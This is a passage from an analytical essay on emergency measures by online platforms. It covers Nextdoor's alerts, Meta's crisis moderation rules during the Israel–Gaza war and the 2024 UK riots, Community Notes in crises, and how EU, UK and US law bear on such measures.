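| July to September 2025 (redesign) | 21.6 | 69 |
| October to December 2025 | 21.0 | 69 |
| January to March 2026 | 22.3 | 62 |
| April to June 2026 | 22.9 | 75 |

Nextdoor had 3% fewer weekly users in the quarter of the redesign than a year earlier, and the number fell again the next quarter. On a February call with investors, Nextdoor (2026) said users had asked for smarter notifications. It called further swings in weekly users "an intentional trade-off" while it worked on notifications, and said it was also limiting its efforts to attract new users.

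This explanation is plausible, since sending fewer pointless notifications would bring fewer people back each week, but it deserves some suspicion because companies like to call bad numbers intentional. If it's true, Nextdoor accepted a loss of weekly users that Citizen's managers seem to have avoided. The loss was temporary, and in August Nextdoor (2026) reported a record number of weekly users, 5% more than a year earlier.

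The recovery doesn't measure safety, and it doesn't show that people came for the alerts, since the company was also changing news, recommendations, notifications and the ranking of the feed at the same time. Nirav Tolia, the chief executive, told investors that the company optimizes for "relevance and action" instead of scrolling. That sounds close to what an emergency feed needs, though the actions he listed include both responding to an alert and finding a local service, which is what local advertisers pay for.

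In March, Nextdoor (2026) added that machine learning helps personalize news and alerts for each neighbour. Choosing alerts by location makes sense, but choosing them by predicted interest would bring back the problem of evacuation notices being ranked low because nobody replies to them. The company also reported that it removes posts that break its rules in a median time of under seven hours, which is reasonable for an insult but far too slow for a false evacuation order. So far, Nextdoor's alerts look like a justified widening of scope that also serves a commercial purpose. If the company published how many people in a danger zone got an alert in time, it would be easier to judge whether public safety or the commercial purpose is taking priority.

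### Meta's temporary rules in the Israel–Gaza war

Meta's emergency measures affect far more people and have mostly changed what its software removes and recommends. The company wrote a Crisis Policy Protocol after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, which it launched in 2020 to review its decisions on individual posts. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) describes the protocol as a set of policy and product actions for risks of imminent harm, in use since 2022.

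On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Violent posts surged, and Meta responded by lowering the confidence threshold at which its software removed posts for hate speech, incitement, bullying or graphic violence. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the software normally removes posts rated at least 90% likely to break the rules, and Meta lowers the threshold to 60%. If 1,000 posts fall between the two thresholds with an average likelihood of 75%, and the estimates are accurate, the change removes 750 posts that break the rules and 250 that don't. In a war, some of those 250 will be evidence of what happened.

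One such post was an Instagram video from the second week of November, which showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal without human review. The Oversight Board's December 2023 ruling, *Al-Shifa Hospital*, says the lower limit may have made this error more likely. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen, showed it only to adults and excluded it from recommendations.

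The Board approved the warning screen but not the exclusion from recommendations. A warning screen lets adults decide whether to watch, whereas exclusion means that many people never get the choice. The Board therefore treated lost reach as a restriction on expression in itself, and found it disproportionate for posts that document or condemn possible war crimes. This reasoning matters for any emergency ranking measure. For an unknown witness with few followers, demotion may be little different from removal, though platforms often present it as the mild alternative.

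Meta told the Board that the lower limits were temporary, but they were still in force on December 11, 65 days after the attack. In October, attackers were using social media to broadcast atrocities. By November, journalists had little access to Gaza, and residents' videos were one of the few ways to learn what was happening there. The lower limits had been a reasonable response to the attackers' broadcasts, but they could do more harm under these later conditions.

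Meta limited the damage by withholding "strikes", the penalties that can lead to a suspended account, when software removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board welcomed this but noted that it doesn't restore the lost posts. The ruling also left the wider problem unsolved. The Board could make Meta restore a video, but Meta still controlled the limits. In a reply quoted by PBS, Meta said there would be no further updates because the Board had made no recommendations.

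### The hostage videos

A second ruling, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, concerns a video of a woman on October 7 begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta changed its rule for such videos several times in two months.

| Date in 2023 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| October 7 | Removed videos of the kidnappings, even if people shared them to condemn the attack |
| October 13 | Announced that it would remove posts clearly identifying hostages |
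| About October 20 | Allowed the videos, with a warning screen, from a list of selected accounts |
| November 16 | Allowed them from everyone, but only in new posts |
| December 5 | Announced the exception |

The Board thought the original ban was right because it protected the hostages' dignity and kept Hamas from using the videos as propaganda. But families soon began sharing the videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and others used them to answer people who denied that the attack had happened. These needs justified widening the policy with an exception, which Meta limited to hostages taken on the day of the attack. The Board criticized Meta for introducing the exception too slowly.

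The case looks worst on control. The selected accounts were in Meta's "cross-check" programme, which gives their posts an extra human review. Meta had described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, but for almost four weeks the programme also gave those accounts more permissive rules than everyone else. Meta had a practical concern that it might not have enough reviewers for everyone, and it is sensible to try a change on a small group first. But the cross-check list was a poor test group because its members already got special treatment and were unlikely to include people such as a hostage's cousin.

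The public learned of the exception about six and a half weeks after it began. Even the Board couldn't find out whether it was part of the Crisis Policy Protocol or staff had improvised it, what would end it, or whether Meta would then resume removing the videos. Without that information, nobody outside the company could apply the four-part test.

Secrecy continued in later conflicts. The Oversight Board's *Add Tools to Stop Policies Causing Information Imbalances During Conflict* concerns posts about the fighting in Syria. Since February 2025, Meta had enforced an unpublished policy on how people could share official communications from Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa. Because the policy was unpublished, users couldn't knowingly follow it or notice if Meta expanded it.

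### Too late for the riots

In Britain, Meta's protocol started too late. On July 29, 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport. False posts blamed a Muslim asylum seeker, and riots broke out the next day and continued until August 7. Meta designated the whole country a temporary high-risk location from August 6 to 20, which allowed it to remove all calls for people to bring weapons to a place in the UK or force their way into high-risk sites.

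By August 6, the riots were nearly over. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) examined three posts from July 31 and August 4. One called for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived. Users reported all three, but Meta's software left them up, and nobody at Meta reviewed them until the Board took the cases. The Board ruled that Meta should have removed all three and acted promptly to stop harmful posts from spreading.

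None of the three posts had many more than 1,000 views, and one had fewer, so they probably didn't change the course of the riots. The Board didn't measure what an earlier start would have achieved. Still, a crisis measure that starts on the eighth day of a nine-day crisis can't do much good. The designation's one advantage over the limits from October 2023 was that it ended after two weeks.

To prevent delays, the Board asked Meta to name a few core conditions that would start the protocol immediately. The conditions on Meta's current list may or may not start it. In June 2025, Meta replied that it was "assessing feasibility", because it wanted to balance a quick response with a principled one.

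Meta's hesitation is understandable, given how often Safety Check's automatic trigger went off. But starting measures unnecessarily does less harm if they end automatically. Meta could start a limited set of measures as soon as certain conditions are met and let them expire after, say, 72 hours unless a named person renews them and publishes the reasons. Extending the measures would then take more effort than ending them.

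The signals Meta now uses to designate a crisis mainly describe its own workload, as did Facebook's test for an emergency in 2020. Its operations staff consider whether reports from users or regulators have risen, whether the usual detection tools are sufficient, and whether the company can enforce its rules accurately and on time. A small town could be in serious danger without adding to that workload. Meta also applied this framework to protests in Türkiye in March 2025. A large protest creates work for moderators, but it isn't necessarily an emergency, and extra restrictions during one can suit the government that people are protesting against.

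### Community Notes in a crisis

Meta also wants to launch Community Notes internationally. In 2025 it replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with these notes, which need approval from users who usually disagree, and then asked the Board which countries to leave out of the launch.

In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advised against introducing notes in countries experiencing a crisis or protracted conflict. The most obvious problem is delay. On X, published notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post in one study and 65.7 hours in another. Only about 8% of notes proposed on X, and about 6% on Meta's platforms, were published.

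At the height of the riots in Britain, for example, five prominent X accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts, and researchers found that one of those posts received a note. The accounts had more than 430 million views. Many of the posts may not have needed correcting, so one in 1,060 isn't a failure rate. But the think tank Demos, cited in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, concluded that notes failed to reduce the effect of the false information that fuelled the violence.

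The Board also worries that notes could themselves do harm. The software learns which groups disagree from how people rated earlier notes, and it models the disagreement along a single line. Suppose the supporters of two large rival parties both dislike a small minority. A note that slanders the minority could win approval from both sides, and the software would count this as agreement across a divide. Armed groups could also organize their supporters to rate notes, and the people with the most to correct in a conflict may have no internet connection.

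Most of this evidence comes from X, as the Board acknowledges, and Meta's version could perform better. Notes also add information without hiding the post, and some studies find that people trust them more than warnings from fact-checkers. The strongest reason for caution is that Meta told the Board it had made no provision for adapting or suspending notes in a crisis, so a tool meant for ordinary times would keep running unchanged.

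Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* (2025, updated June 2026) that it would implement the advice "in part". It said it would consider the Board's criteria and gave elections as an example of when it might delay a launch, but it made no firm promise to keep notes out of countries in crisis.

### When a useful measure lapses

When Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes in the United States, it also gave up a way to slow dangerous rumours, because a note has no effect on a post's ranking. During the British riots, fact-checkers rated several posts that gave a false name for the Southport attacker. Meta labelled these posts, stopped recommending them and ranked them lower in followers' feeds, by its own account within hours of their appearance. Outside the United States, Meta has renewed fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 with less money, according to media reports cited by the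 Oversight Board.

This is the opposite of mission creep. A company introduces a measure under intense public attention, and the measure lapses once the attention passes, even though the danger remains. Facebook had already followed this pattern when it withdrew its 2020 measures about a month before the attack on the Capitol.

In 2022, Accountable Tech's *What's worse than an insurrection?* listed safeguards missing before that year's US midterm elections. Facebook had broken up its civic integrity team and was withdrawing support from CrowdTangle, which journalists used to see which posts were spreading. Samidh Chakrabarti, the team's former head, noted that Meta's midterm plans didn't mention temporary ranking changes. In Chakrabarti's view, such changes mattered much more than any specific content rule.

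Accountable Tech campaigns against the company, and its list contains only losses. Its headline claim that Facebook cut its core election staff by 80% relies on a New York Times report that more than 300 people worked on the 2020 election and about 60 focused mainly on elections in 2022. The report also says that other employees split their time, so the real cut was probably smaller. A midterm election may also need fewer staff than a presidential one. But many candidates in 2022 still claimed that the 2020 election had been stolen, so the problem that had prompted the ranking changes remained.

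It is harder to notice when an emergency measure lapses than when it widens. People complain about unwanted alerts, but nobody is told when a safeguard ends. End dates can make this worse if measures expire automatically. A better rule would require someone to check before the end date whether the danger has passed, and to publish the answer.

### Who may order a change

Companies controlled all of these measures. Governments could set limits by law or take some control, and the European Union has gone furthest. Its Digital Services Act contains two crisis provisions, aimed mainly at platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

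| | Article 36 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Binding decision by the European Commission | Voluntary protocol agreed in advance |
| Scope | A serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health |
| Duration | Up to three months, with an extension of up to three more | No fixed limit, but a protocol should set out how to decide when its measures end |
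| Purpose | To limit a platform's contribution to the threat | To prepare steps such as displaying official information prominently |
| Control | The Commission, if a board of national regulators recommends it | The Commission and the companies that take part |

Under Article 36, the Commission can require a platform to assess whether it is contributing to the threat, take proportionate measures and report on them. The platform chooses the measures, so the Commission can't order Facebook to put a particular newspaper first. Lawmakers added the article after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Digital-rights groups objected that an early version would let the Commission declare an emergency by itself and without a clear time limit. The final text requires the regulators' recommendation and sets the three-month limit.

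The Commission must publish any decision it makes under Article 36, and by late 2025 it had published none. After October 7, 2023, it used the Act's ordinary powers, for example by formally demanding information from X about the spread of illegal content. Article 48 had also produced little, though in November 2025 the Commission announced plans for a protocol on incidents and crises. The EU's safeguards therefore look well designed but remain untested in an emergency.

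Britain had fewer powers to use in August 2024, because the main duties in its Online Safety Act were not yet in force. The regulator, Ofcom, could only publish an open letter urging platforms to act before those duties began. In June 2025, it proposed that certain platforms prepare a crisis protocol and review their performance after each crisis, and that large ones keep a dedicated channel open for the police. It also proposed keeping posts that may be illegal out of recommendations until someone has reviewed them. Ofcom planned to make its final decisions in 2026. Such proposals take effect only after Ofcom puts them in a code of practice and Parliament has had a chance to reject it.

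These proposals focus more on preparation than control, since Ofcom would not decide that a riot had begun or choose what people see. A protocol might have helped Meta act before August 6, but Meta already had one, so the benefit would depend largely on whether Ofcom required a clear trigger.

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from ordering most changes of this kind, so the argument has been about informal pressure. Two states and several social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue, so it didn't decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms or only persuaded them. A month earlier, in NRA v. Vullo, the Court had unanimously held that officials may not threaten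 companies to make them punish or suppress someone else's speech.

A third case from that summer, Moody v. NetChoice, bears more directly on ranking. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it arranges a feed by its own content standards. It left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. So a platform that adds a term for reliable news or civility to its ranking formula may have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks. That would make redirection safer for a company that chooses it, but harder for a government to require. Official phone alerts largely avoid the problem because the government is speaking for itself through a separate channel.

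The case for public powers is strongest where companies have shown they can't be trusted to limit themselves. Frame overrode Citizen's policy during a manhunt, and Meta changed its rules on hostage videos without telling the public. A law can require an end date, a published reason and a right of appeal, and can apply the same rules to every large platform.

The argument against this is that governments also make mistakes and have their own interests. In Altadena, where the evacuation order came late, a feed restricted to official information would have hidden posts by neighbours who could already see the flames. Later governments will also have any power that a careful government creates for floods. The Oversight Board notes that authorities around the world have used laws against "fake news" as a pretext for censoring journalists and dissidents.

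Government control over procedure seems much safer than control over content. A government could require every large platform to announce an emergency ranking measure on the day it starts, along with its purpose, the area it covers, the person responsible and the date it will end. It could also require a public report afterward. These rules would not let a minister choose which posts people see, but under them the public would have learned of Meta's exception for selected accounts in October 2023 instead of December.
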